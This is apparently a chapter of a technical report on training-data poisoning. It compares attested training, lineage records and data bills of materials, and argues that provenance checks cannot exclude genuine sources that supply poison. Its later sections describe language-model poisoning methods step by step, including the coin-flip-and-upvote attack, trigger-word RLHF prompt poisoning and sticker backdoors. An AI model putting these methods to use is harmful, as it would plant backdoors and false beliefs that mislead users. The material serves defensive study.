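A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. For training, the provider publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which are short strings that fix their contents without disclosing them. The provider then proves that the declared training procedure turns the committed dataset into the committed model. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the training procedure must be disclosed even if the data stays private, because the procedure is part of what the verifier checks.

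A regulator could then ask further questions about data it never sees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data. Auditors can later choose a calculation to run on the model or the data, and the developer returns the result with a proof. For example, the sign company could prove that no vehicle supplied more than 100 images to the snapshot without handing over any photographs.

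The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. The proof has to cover the model's predictions, the gradients computed from its errors, and the update to its parameters at every training step. Early proofs handled only simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, too long for a model that the company replaces every week.

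Fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the existing model and trains a small set of added parameters, leaves much less to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of complete LoRA training steps for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, or two to four days for 10,000 steps, and that verifying the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds.

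The design by Akgül and colleagues ties the proof to a manifest of the data and also covers how the program picks examples for each step, so that undeclared images cannot enter training. The proof needs simplified arithmetic, which reduced accuracy somewhat, raising perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent. The team concludes that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but bases this on its own measurements in a preprint.

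Liang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model. In their system, called a proof of training, the trainer instead proves how well a finished model scores on test texts chosen by an auditor. The trainer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, and so cannot tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but this is not the time for a complete proof. The proof is not evidence of what data the model learned from, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

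### Faithful training on a poisoned snapshot

The table compares how the three methods would respond to different events at the training provider, assuming the TEE is intact and the zero-knowledge proof covers every training step.

| What happens | TEE record | Transcript check | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains on half the snapshot | The code or data hash differs | Probably caught | No valid proof |
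| An employee adds 500 images | The data hash differs | Probably missed | No valid proof |
| An employee slightly edits the finished model | The model hash differs | Probably missed | No valid proof |
| The provider trains correctly on a snapshot that a driver has poisoned | Valid | Passes | Valid |

In the last row, the provider has done nothing wrong. The driver's stickered stop signs were already in 3e05 when the company's engineers computed its golden value, so better attestation only makes it more certain that the model learned from them.

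Atlas's threat model does not cover users who poison training data. In the lifecycle that Spoczynski and colleagues describe, a deployed model's clients generate new data, which returns to the pipeline to improve the training set. The design treats these users as trusted. The attackers it considers are training providers, the sites that distribute models and datasets, and the producers of those models and datasets. It mentions malicious users only as people who attack a finished model, for example by trying to copy it, and leaves them out of scope.

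The driver could instead be counted as a producer, because he creates part of the dataset. Atlas guards against dishonest producers, mainly those who omit or misstate what went into their work, by recording every input and change. But the driver does neither, so the record of his image is accurate.

Attested training therefore helps most against an untrusted training provider, undeclared data and outside interference with the run, which is part of route 6. It also makes some forms of routes 3 and 7 detectable, because a snapshot altered on its way to the provider or a model replaced after training will not match the signed record. It only partly closes route 6, because a TEE, like a Level 3 build platform, will run a tampered library that the company has approved. Route 5 also stays open if the base model's publisher planted a backdoor.

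Attested training does not protect against poisoning by malicious drivers, impostors, bribed labellers or insiders (routes 1, 2, 4 and 8), because their poison is already in the snapshot when the provider receives it.

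## Lineage and data bills of materials

Attested training can tie release 8d17 to snapshot 3e05, but it identifies the snapshot only by its hash. The company needs lineage to find out which vehicles' images are in that snapshot and which other models were trained on them.

Provenance describes the origin of one artifact and the process that made it. Lineage links many such records so that an engineer can trace them in both directions. She can trace 8d17 back to the snapshot, then to a single photograph, then to the vehicle that took it. From the photograph, she can also find every snapshot that included it and every model trained on those snapshots. Cesarano and Monperrus describe lineage as a graph whose nodes are artifacts and whose edges are transformations, such as labelling or training.

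Tracing an artifact forwards to everything built from it is usually harder than tracing it back to its inputs, because a provenance record lists an artifact's inputs but not its later uses. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the public image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators derive from the same data, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus nobody could list them all.

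Each model also affects the next model's training data, because its confidence scores help decide which images the vehicles upload. If a backdoored release classified a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence, the company would receive that image only if the driver objected. Correctly labelled images of stickered stop signs, which could weaken the backdoor, would then rarely reach the next snapshot. A snapshot's lineage should therefore include the release that selected its images.

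Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent AI lineage, because a model has several parents, training is not deterministic and different organisations carry out the steps. The first reason seems overstated, since the provenance statement for the weekly run lists the code, snapshot and base model as separate inputs. The third is more serious, because no format can supply information that another organisation never recorded. For example, a data supplier may change its cleaning procedure without announcing a new version. Unless the buyer's pipeline recorded the state of the source when it acquired the data, nobody can later establish which procedure was used.

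### How much detail to keep

The company can record lineage for whole datasets, for each source or batch, or for single records.

| Level | Entries per week | A question it can answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 | Which models trained on snapshot 3e05? | Little beyond computing the hash |
| Source (here, a vehicle) | 20,000 | Which snapshots contain images from vehicle 1183, and how many? | Keeping vehicle identifiers, which relate to people |
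| Single record | 1,000,000 | Who labelled this image, and which models learned from it? | Carrying an identifier through every tool, and holding far more personal data |

Lineage entries need little storage. If each record's entry takes 200 bytes, they add up to 200 megabytes a week and about 10 gigabytes a year, far less than the images. Most of the work is making every labelling tool, filter and resizing script pass on the record's identifier, because if a single step drops it, the record's lineage can no longer be traced through that step.

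Recording lineage by source takes fewer resources, but it helps only if the groups match the source being investigated. Suppose the contractor distributes 880,000 of the million images at random among its 50 workers for labelling. If one worker took bribes, lineage by vehicle helps little, because he has handled images from thousands of vehicles. Recording a worker identifier with each label narrows the search to about 17,600 images.

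### What a data bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is an inventory of the components in a program. A data bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the datasets used to build a model, including their sources and versions. The two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.

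SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) was originally for software, but version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) also covers AI models and datasets. Each has its own profile, which is a set of fields for one kind of component. The Dataset profile, for example, covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to obtain it. Typed relationships connect the entries, so a file can record which dataset a model was trained on.

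CycloneDX treats a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model and its training. Each training dataset is a separate component of type "data". This mapping comes from *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a program that would check AI bills of materials for missing fields.

In either format, the sign company's entry for one snapshot could hold the following information, simplified here and with invented hashes.

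| Field | Entry for snapshot 3e05 | Relevance to poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 20,000 enrolled vehicles, with counts for each in source table 44ea | Shows who could have supplied poisoned images |
| Collection period | 4 to 11 September 2026 | Narrows the search once an attack has a date |
| Collection method | Upload on low confidence or driver override, as judged by release 6f0a | Shows how an attacker could get an image selected |
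| Labeller | Contractor, 880,000 labels; drivers, 120,000 | Separates bribed workers from malicious drivers |
| Hash | 3e05, covering images and labels | Ties the entry to exact data |
| Preprocessing | Script 2ab6 drops duplicates and unreadable images, and blurs faces | Identifies code that could have altered the data |
| Parent dataset | Raw uploads, 7c4d, 1,080,000 images | Allows a comparison before and after filtering |
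| Licence | Customer terms, version 12 | None |
| Sensitivity | Personal data, including places and times | None directly, but limits who may see the details |

A file can follow the SPDX format and omit nearly all of this. The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile, version 3.0.1, concern only licences. Each dataset must have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the file's author believes applies. A dataset whose source and labellers are unknown could satisfy both rules.

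SPDX 3.1, the next version, may improve on this. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that the first release candidate captures more information about provenance and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. But SPDX issued that candidate for testing and warned that features might change or disappear before the final release.

### Official guidance and actual practice

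Cybersecurity agencies began to agree on what AI inventories should contain when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a shared vision in June 2025. In May 2026 the group published a list of minimum elements, which it describes as voluntary (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The elements fall into seven groups: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators.

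Most of the fields in the sample entry fit into one of the ten dataset elements. The provenance element covers the contributing sources or organisations, the collection method, the processing and labelling steps, the creator and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. Other elements cover the dataset's hash and any dataset it largely derives from.

The G7 list includes a version and a timestamp for models but neither for datasets, and it has no element for a dataset's collection period. A unique identifier may be enough for a public dataset that never changes. The sign company produces a new snapshot every week, so it should record the collection period explicitly.

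CISA's guidance, published in July 2026, applies to all software but does not cover AI-specific elements. It permits an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. The sign company could therefore meet CISA's minimum with an SBOM that omits all the training images and the recogniser's class list.

CISA is more demanding about completeness and asks for every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus studied 48 open-source projects typical of AI systems and found that their 4,664 declared direct dependencies led to 11,508 packages. An inventory of declared dependencies alone would therefore omit most of those packages.

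CISA also asks authors to state whether a missing value is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Without that statement, an empty labeller field in a training data record could mean that nobody labelled the data, that nobody kept a record of who did, or that the company is protecting a contractor's identity.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations. Participants discussed treating models and datasets as supply-chain artifacts and recording the sources of training data, which the report lists among the ideas not raised at earlier summits. They also complained about the volume of SLSA and in-toto metadata they already had to verify. The sample is small, but the discussion suggests that data inventories were not yet routine.

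An inventory that the training platform generates during training, from the files it reads, is better evidence than one assembled afterwards. Bennet describes a tool that assembles AI and dataset inventories from user guides, Hugging Face pages and code repositories, and flags conflicts between these sources. It could help with older models that have no inventory. But several pages may repeat one false claim by the publisher, and anything the publisher never wrote down will still be missing. The G7 group and CISA both ask authors to state at what stage they generated an inventory, which helps recipients tell the two kinds apart.

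### Accurate inventories that hide the source

A publisher's inventory of the datasets behind a base model helps recipients find honest mistakes, but if it is unsigned, they cannot rely on it against an attacker, even when it is complete and correct. An intruder who substitutes another base model can rewrite the inventory to match. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that experiment trackers, which many teams use to log training runs, typically provide only unauthenticated metadata of this kind.

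A signature on an inventory would show who vouches for it, but that party may not be the one who knows the facts. Both sets of guidance distinguish an inventory's author from the component's producer. For example, a consultant could sign an inventory for a dataset that another company collected, relying entirely on that company's description.

An entry can also be signed and correct but too coarse to show how much each source contributed. Suppose the company lists "user feedback, March" as one component, although it consists of 480,000 corrections from 9,600 drivers. The entry would look the same whether each driver sent 50 corrections or one driver sent 20,000. It should at least give the number of sources and the largest contribution. It can also include the hash of a private table with a count for each driver, so that the company can later show the table to an auditor, who can check that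 nobody has changed it.

If the training data includes synthetic data, the inventory also needs to cover the models that generated it. The company might use an image generator to make 40,000 pictures of signs in snow, which its vehicles rarely photograph. If someone has poisoned the generator, the pictures may pass the effects on to the company's model. The entry needs the generator's name, version and hash, because "made with an image generator" is too vague to check against a warning about a particular generator. It also needs a link to the generator's own inventory. A model that suggests labels for real photographs needs the same kind of entry, because its errors also enter the training data.

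Inspecting the synthetic data is not a reliable alternative, because the influence in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments persisted even after every reference to its subject was removed. The inventory would not have detected that influence either, but an investigator could have used the inventory to identify the model that produced the text.

Finally, ordinary data cleaning can destroy lineage. Suppose ten vehicles under one attacker's control each upload a near-identical picture of the same stickered sign. The company's software keeps one picture with its vehicle identifier and discards the other nine along with their identifiers. Removing the copies weakens the attack, but it also removes the evidence that ten vehicles took part. The remaining record should keep the identifiers of all ten.

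Labels also lose their lineage when three workers vote on each image and the database stores only the majority answer. If two of them are taking bribes, the record shows a normal label and omits the honest worker's objection. Keeping all three votes takes only a few bytes per image. If someone else merged the data years ago, the company may be unable to recover the sources, and its inventory should list them as unknown.

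### Lineage as a record of people

A lineage record that can trace a poisoned image to a vehicle can do the same for every other image. If the record includes times and places, it also shows where customers drive. Spoczynski and colleagues therefore make controlled disclosure a design requirement for Atlas, so that participants can decide who has access to their datasets.

The company can publish the dataset-level entry with hashes of the vehicle and record tables, and keep the tables themselves private. Under CISA's rule, it would mark the private details as withheld, and it should give recipients a way to ask about them.

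Within the company, most engineers don't need real vehicle identifiers. They can work with pseudonyms that a separate team computes as

pseudonym = HMAC( key, vehicle identifier ‖ period )

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key. An ordinary hash would not do, since anyone could hash all 20,000 identifiers and match the results. The team that holds the key can still identify a vehicle when an investigation justifies it.

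The period determines how long the company can follow a driver under one pseudonym. If the period is a month, each vehicle gets a new pseudonym every month, and an engineer cannot assemble a year of someone's journeys from a single code. But a driver caught in September may have tried out his stickers in March, and the company can find those earlier uploads only if it still has the key and the vehicle's identifier. Deleting old keys protects drivers' privacy but makes old attacks harder to trace, so the company needs a retention time it can defend on both grounds.

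Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymised data is still personal data for a company that can link it back to a person. The regulation also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims.

A malicious driver could exploit this right by asking the company to erase his images after a poisoned release has shipped. If the company also erases all the lineage entries, the backdoor stays in the model but the evidence of how it got there is gone.

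One compromise is to delete the image, label, pseudonym, time and place, but keep a random record number and the hashes of the snapshots that contained the image. The company can then tell which releases were trained on data it has since erased, but not whether 300 erased records came from one driver or many. Keeping the pseudonym would let it tell, but it would need a legal basis for doing so.

The company can avoid part of this conflict by screening a vehicle's uploads before erasing them. The regulation normally allows up to a month to respond to a request, though the company may not delay without good reason. If the screening misses an attack, erasing the uploads still destroys any evidence they contained.

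### What an inventory contributes on route 5

A bill of materials is most useful against route 5, the substitution of a third-party dataset or base model. Suppose researchers announce that base model c417 contains a backdoor. If every weekly release has a bill of materials, engineers can search for c417 and find the affected releases in minutes. Otherwise, they have to go through old scripts and download logs to work out which releases used it.

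An inventory can show that a component is absent only if the inventory is complete. CISA wants an SBOM to be thorough enough for its recipient to rule out a new vulnerability when the affected component is not listed. For training data this inference is often unsafe, because the publisher of the base model may not have declared what it was trained on. The company's inventory could list c417 correctly and still not show that c417 was trained on a recalled dataset.

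The company also cannot find an undeclared component from the inventory alone. It has to compare the inventory with another source, such as the hashes its training platform recorded during the run. It can also hash the files a supplier delivers and compare them with the published hashes of a recalled dataset. This would reveal undeclared exact copies, but not images the supplier had resized.

The G7 group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI is not enough to increase security on its own, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This works best for components that many organisations share. A private snapshot such as 3e05 is unlikely to appear in a public advisory, because nobody outside the company has examined it.

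An inventory doesn't detect poison by itself. If the driver with the yellow stickers contributes 50 images to next week's snapshot, the company's entry will correctly list his vehicle among the sources, along with the collection period, the labellers and the hash. These details will help once somebody suspects his images, but the entry gives no reason to suspect them.

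## Authentic inputs with poisoned content

The driver with the yellow stickers passes every control described so far, even when the controls are well built. Any check of this kind that rejects his images must also reject those of honest drivers.

### Three premises

A record in the pipeline consists of content and provenance data. The content, x, is an image with its label. The provenance data, m, is everything the company knows about where x came from, such as the vehicle identifier, the time, the camera software and the signature. The argument rests on three premises:

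- **P1.** The attacker is a genuine source, or controls one.
- **P2.** The attacker can obtain valid provenance data m for x whether or not x is honest.
- **P3.** The check reads m and confirms that m belongs to x, but it does not judge the merit of x.

P3 means that the check has this form:

accept(x, m) = bound(m, x) AND approved(m)

The first part is true if the signature in m covers the hash of x. The second is true if m satisfies the company's rules, for instance that the vehicle is enrolled and its key is current. The check hashes x, but the hash only shows whether x is the content that somebody signed.

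Suppose a record from the attacker and one from an honest driver have equivalent provenance, meaning that their provenance data agree on everything the rules test. By P1 and P2, the attacker can produce such a record with a valid signature. Both parts of the check then give the same result for both records, so the company cannot use this check to keep the honest record and reject the attacker's.

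Provenance checks still help against poisoning because they keep out anyone who is not a genuine source. The company can also tighten its rules until they exclude the attacker, but it then loses every honest record with the same provenance, and the damage depends on how many of those there are.

### A sticker on a real sign

Suppose the driver puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign at a quiet junction. When he drives past, the recogniser correctly reads "stop", but he overrides it with "speed limit 80". On the same day, an honest driver elsewhere passes a faded 80 sign that the recogniser misreads as "stop", and she enters the same correction.

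| Field | Malicious driver | Honest driver |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1183, enrolled | 6402, enrolled |
| Signature and certificate | Valid | Valid |
| Camera software | Approved version | Approved version |
| Reason for upload | Driver override | Driver override |
| Recogniser's prediction | Stop | Stop |
| Driver's correction | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| What stood by the road | Stop sign with a yellow sticker | Faded 80 sign |

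Only the last row matters for the model, and the provenance data does not include it. The company cannot simply distrust overrides, because it collects them mainly to correct the recogniser's mistakes.

The attacker may not need a vehicle. Suppose he puts yellow stickers on 40 real 80 km/h signs along busy roads. The stickers make the recogniser less confident, so passing vehicles upload images of the signs with valid signatures. The contractor's staff correctly label these images "80 km/h". If each sign leads to ten uploads, the snapshot gains 400 images in which a yellow sticker always appears on an 80 km/h sign. The next model might learn that association and classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as an 80 km/h sign.

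The model might also ignore the stickers, because a stop sign's shape and colour are strong clues to its meaning. Experiments would have to show whether the attack works. If it does, it works even though every driver and labeller was honest and every record was accurate. P1 could therefore be weakened to say only that the attacker can arrange what a genuine source sees, and the argument would still hold.

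Stickers on stop signs are a worse choice for this version of the attack. Honest labellers would still label the signs "stop", and a model trained on those images would learn to ignore the stickers.

### One user, a coin and a few hundred votes

Chatbots provide the closest experimental evidence. Many companies let users upvote or downvote answers, then train the next model to give more answers like the ones people upvoted, a process called preference tuning. Users can choose the question and the vote but cannot write the answer, which seems to leave little room for poisoning.

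Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe a way around this restriction. One of their examples promotes a false claim about an invented animal, the "wag":

1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that the wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists.
2. He adds the question he really cares about, "What is a wag?"
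3. When the model gives the false answer, he upvotes it.
4. The company adds his votes to those of other users and tunes the model on all of them.
5. Another user later asks about wags, with no mention of a coin.

The coin makes the vote effective because there is nothing to upvote if the model never gives the false answer, and an upvote teaches the model little if it always does. With the coin prompt, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters gave it 47 and 68 per cent of the time. The team used GPT-5 only to test the prompt.

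In most of the experiments, the votes entered training through a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which minimises

loss = average of [ 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ) ]

r = log( probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the old one )

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and z₀ measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. For an upvoted answer, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes that answer more likely. The formula has no term for the user's reason for voting.

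The standard experiment used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. If all 200 were upvotes, one determined attacker could collect them in roughly 300 to 470 conversations at the measured rates.

The team tested the model by having it choose between a true and a false statement. Before tuning, it chose the false statement about wags 5 per cent of the time. After tuning, it did so 51 per cent of the time if the attacker had used the coin prompt alone, which is about what guessing would give, and 65 per cent if the attacker had also added the target question. For false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

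The results were much weaker when the team asked open questions, which are closer to normal use. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model's answers about wags and share prices did not change. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* lists 11 per cent for the invented animals and 8 per cent for the news, both at large volumes.

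Insecure code was the exception. The attacker upvoted programs containing the setting `verify=False`, which stops a program from checking that it has reached the genuine server. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the tuned model used this setting in 60 per cent of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim. The coding result is the most worrying of their findings for a company that retrains a coding assistant on user votes.

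They also argue that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues had found for backdoors. In the same multiple-choice test, they report a 73 per cent success rate on the financial news with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Their figures need some caution, since the poster gives 86.7 per cent for a result the paper puts at 80.7. *PoisonBench* (2024), a test of 21 models on preference data, instead relates the attack's effect to the poisoned share of the data. In a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so the two findings need not conflict.

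The set-up has other limits. The team used a script to pair coin prompts with prepared answers and assign the votes, rather than collecting votes on a live service. They chose small open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. They repeated the experiment with another tuning method, Direct Preference Optimization, and call the effect comparable, but the false claim gained only about 11 per cent in multiple choice and appeared in 5 per cent of open answers.

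The experiment therefore shows that votes from an ordinary account can change what a model does elsewhere, but not that one user can rewrite a commercial chatbot's answers about the stock market. All three premises hold: the attacker has a genuine account, his votes are properly recorded, and a check on the account would not test whether wags exist. Provenance helps even less here than with the road signs, because the false text really did come from the company's own model, and a signed log of the conversation would correctly record that.

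### Poisoning with prompts alone

An attacker may be able to poison a model without casting votes. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies users who supply only prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference tuning, a separate reward model learns from people's ratings and then scores the chatbot's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, the prompts in this last stage came only from users.

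The attack exploits a reward model's mistakes. The attacker uses his own substitute models to look for prompts that lead to toxic answers that the reward model scores highly. He adds a trigger word, such as a politician's name, and submits the prompts as a normal user. If the company trains on them, the chatbot earns high rewards for being toxic whenever the trigger appears. A second version of the attack adds a computed string of characters to each prompt so that the chatbot repeats a chosen toxic sentence.

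Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 users could supply 1 per cent of the prompts, but the number appears to be lower based on their own figures. InstructGPT's users contributed 37.56 prompts on average, so 2 to 6 average users could supply 1 per cent of a set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts.

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the trigger raised the toxicity of answers from a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters by 26.5 per cent with the first version and 226.9 per cent with the second. The larger increase was from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale where 1 is the most toxic. More poison did not reliably do more damage, and at 5 per cent the increases were only 7.6 and 36.2 per cent. On the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, triggered answers were less toxic after one combination of attack and dataset than after clean training.

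The results are uneven enough to make the exact percentages doubtful, and the reward models were small toxicity or sentiment classifiers, not the ones commercial developers use. The experiment still supports P2 in an extreme form. The attacker did not label or rate anything, so a provenance check could only have confirmed, correctly, that a user typed the prompt.

### Attacks on deployed systems

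A spam filter that learns from its users' mail also learns from whatever spammers send them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. They also designed a focused attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular messages.

Spammers later tried something similar on Gmail. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spammer groups marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let them through. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, and says that Google saw such attempts regularly. He does not say how far any of them shifted the filter.

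Anyone with a Gmail account can report a message as "not spam", so Google could authenticate every report and still be misled. Bursztein also describes forums that sell accounts in bulk. Reports from a stolen account would belong under route 2, records sent under a false or stolen identity, while reports from an account the spammer opened belong under route 1.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is more famous but is weaker evidence of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016, expecting it to improve through contact with users, but within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. That does not establish that the users changed the model's parameters, and a chatbot can also misbehave because of what is in the current conversation. The incident does show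 that people can quickly organise to abuse a system that invites their input.

### Objection to P1: admit fewer sources

The company could accept images only from people it knows. Suppose it collects data from 200 vehicles driven by its own employees, and one driver in 10,000 in the general population would try to poison the model. The chance of at least one attacker among n randomly chosen drivers is

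1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

which is about 86 per cent for 20,000 drivers and 2 per cent for 200. The real benefit is probably larger, because attackers are not randomly distributed. Someone who wants to poison the recogniser can buy an enrolled car, but he would find it harder to get hired.

The drawback is reduced coverage. If 200 vehicles each supply 50 images a week, they produce 10,000 images, 1 per cent of the present snapshot, and they will miss most of the unusual signs and remote roads that make field data valuable. A chatbot company that stops using customers' votes similarly learns only from the questions it thought to ask.

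Vetting makes P1 less likely to be true but does not affect the rest of the argument. If one employee is malicious, the check is no more effective against him than against the driver with the stickers. Vetting also does not protect against stickers on public signs, because employees would photograph them just as anyone else would. A middle course is to keep all the sources but limit how much each can contribute, which is a form of filtering by source.

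### Objection to P2: make the camera vouch for the scene

P2 would fail if an attacker could obtain valid provenance only for honest images. A camera that signs each picture at capture with a protected key seems to come close to ensuring this. Consumers can now buy such cameras, and the early history of one model is a useful test of the idea.

In late August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to make it sign pictures it had not taken. According to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which overlays a new shot on an older raw image from the memory card. The camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from another camera, and signed the combined picture as its own.

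Horshack owned two of these cameras and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to take a raw photograph of a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", moved the memory card to the signing camera, and got a signed copy, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and had the camera sign an exact digital copy of it.

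Nikon suspended the service and said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, but neither step fully contained the damage. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service. Invalidating a certificate also helps only if the person verifying a picture checks whether the certificate is still valid, and the available validation tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed validation. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images.

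The sign company's cameras should therefore sign only data that comes straight from the sensor, with no feature that mixes in stored files. Its upload server and training job should both check for revoked certificates. The company also needs a plan for a flaw that affects a whole camera model, because revoking 20,000 certificates would block genuine images along with forged ones.

But a perfect repair would guarantee only that the camera's sensor recorded this light at this time, and an attacker can control the light.

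| What the attacker does | Is "this camera captured this image" true? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds in a generated file through a software flaw | No | Fixing the flaw and cancelling the certificates |
| Photographs a picture on a screen | Yes | Depth sensing, or several frames taken while moving |
| Puts a sticker on a real sign and drives past | Yes | Nothing about the capture, because the scene is real |

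Horshack's first test involved a photograph of an image on a screen. If he had taken it with the signing camera, he would not have needed the flaw. A vehicle can detect this trick more easily than a handheld camera can, because it records many frames from different distances as it approaches a sign, along with its position and speed. A flat picture held in front of the lens would not change across those frames as a real sign would, so the attacker would have to build a convincing roadside scene.

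Attesting the capture device therefore narrows P2 by ruling out fabricated images or making them more expensive. It cannot make P2 false for a staged scene, and a sticker costs less than the equipment needed to fake a drive with a screen. Attestation helps even less with chatbot votes. The company could require proof that a person pressed the button in its official app, but the attacker in the coin experiment could press that button and meet the requirement.

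### Objection to P3: look at the content

The most effective response is to drop the restriction in P3 and examine the images. A person who sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80" can tell that the label is wrong. If the company also sent the contractor the images that drivers now label, the contractor's workload would grow by about 14 per cent and the simplest version of the attack would usually fail. Comparing each label with a map of known signs would take even less work where such a map exists.

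Checking records for bad content is a real defence, but it is no longer a provenance control. Its strength depends on how well the reviewer or the software can recognise a bad record, which a valid signature does not improve. It will also fail in different cases from a provenance control. For example, a reviewer has no reason to object to the stickered 80 signs, because their labels are correct.

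Content inspection is harder when the bad records resemble what the company wants to collect. Developers gather harmful prompts on purpose to teach a chatbot to refuse them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) points out that they therefore cannot find the poison simply by searching the training data for harmful material. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the reward model inspected the content of every answer, but the attacker had chosen prompts whose answers it would misjudge.

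Searching the upvoted programs for `verify=False` is easy once someone knows to look for it. Rejecting a false report about the Federal Reserve is harder, because the company would need a reliable source for what the Federal Reserve had done. The coin experiment falls somewhere between these two in difficulty. A filter could look for prompts that ask the model to choose between two prepared answers, but Hillel and colleagues also tried versions with a random bit and with a game, and these worked about as well.

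Testing the finished model can also reveal poisoned content. Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a "golden" set of examples that every version must classify correctly. These tests would help catch a spam filter that had shifted far enough to let obvious spam through, but they would miss the sticker backdoor unless the golden set included stop signs with yellow stickers.

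The company will probably want to keep a signed record that a reviewer approved each image. When the training job later verifies that record, it is again checking provenance. The check confirms that reviewer 12 approved the image, but the company still has to assume that the reviewer was careful and honest.

### Labellers and insiders

A dishonest reviewer is an example of route 4, in which an authorised labeller supplies false labels. An insider who approves poisoned material (route 8) poses the same problem as the malicious driver. In each case, the attacker already has the authority that the check confirms.

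| Route | Authority the attacker holds | What a valid check confirms | Honest record with equivalent provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious driver | An enrolled vehicle | Vehicle 1183 sent this image and correction | Another driver's true correction |
| 4. Bribed labeller | A labelling account | Worker 31 gave this label | Worker 31's correct labels |
| 8. Insider | The key for approving snapshots | The responsible engineer approved this snapshot | Last week's clean snapshot |

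Authentic inputs can also carry poisoned content when an outsider takes over an authorised process, as in the TanStack compromise, where malicious code ran inside the genuine release workflow. The same can happen with a frontrunning edit to Wikipedia, made just before a snapshot is taken, since anyone may edit and the snapshot accurately records what the page contained.

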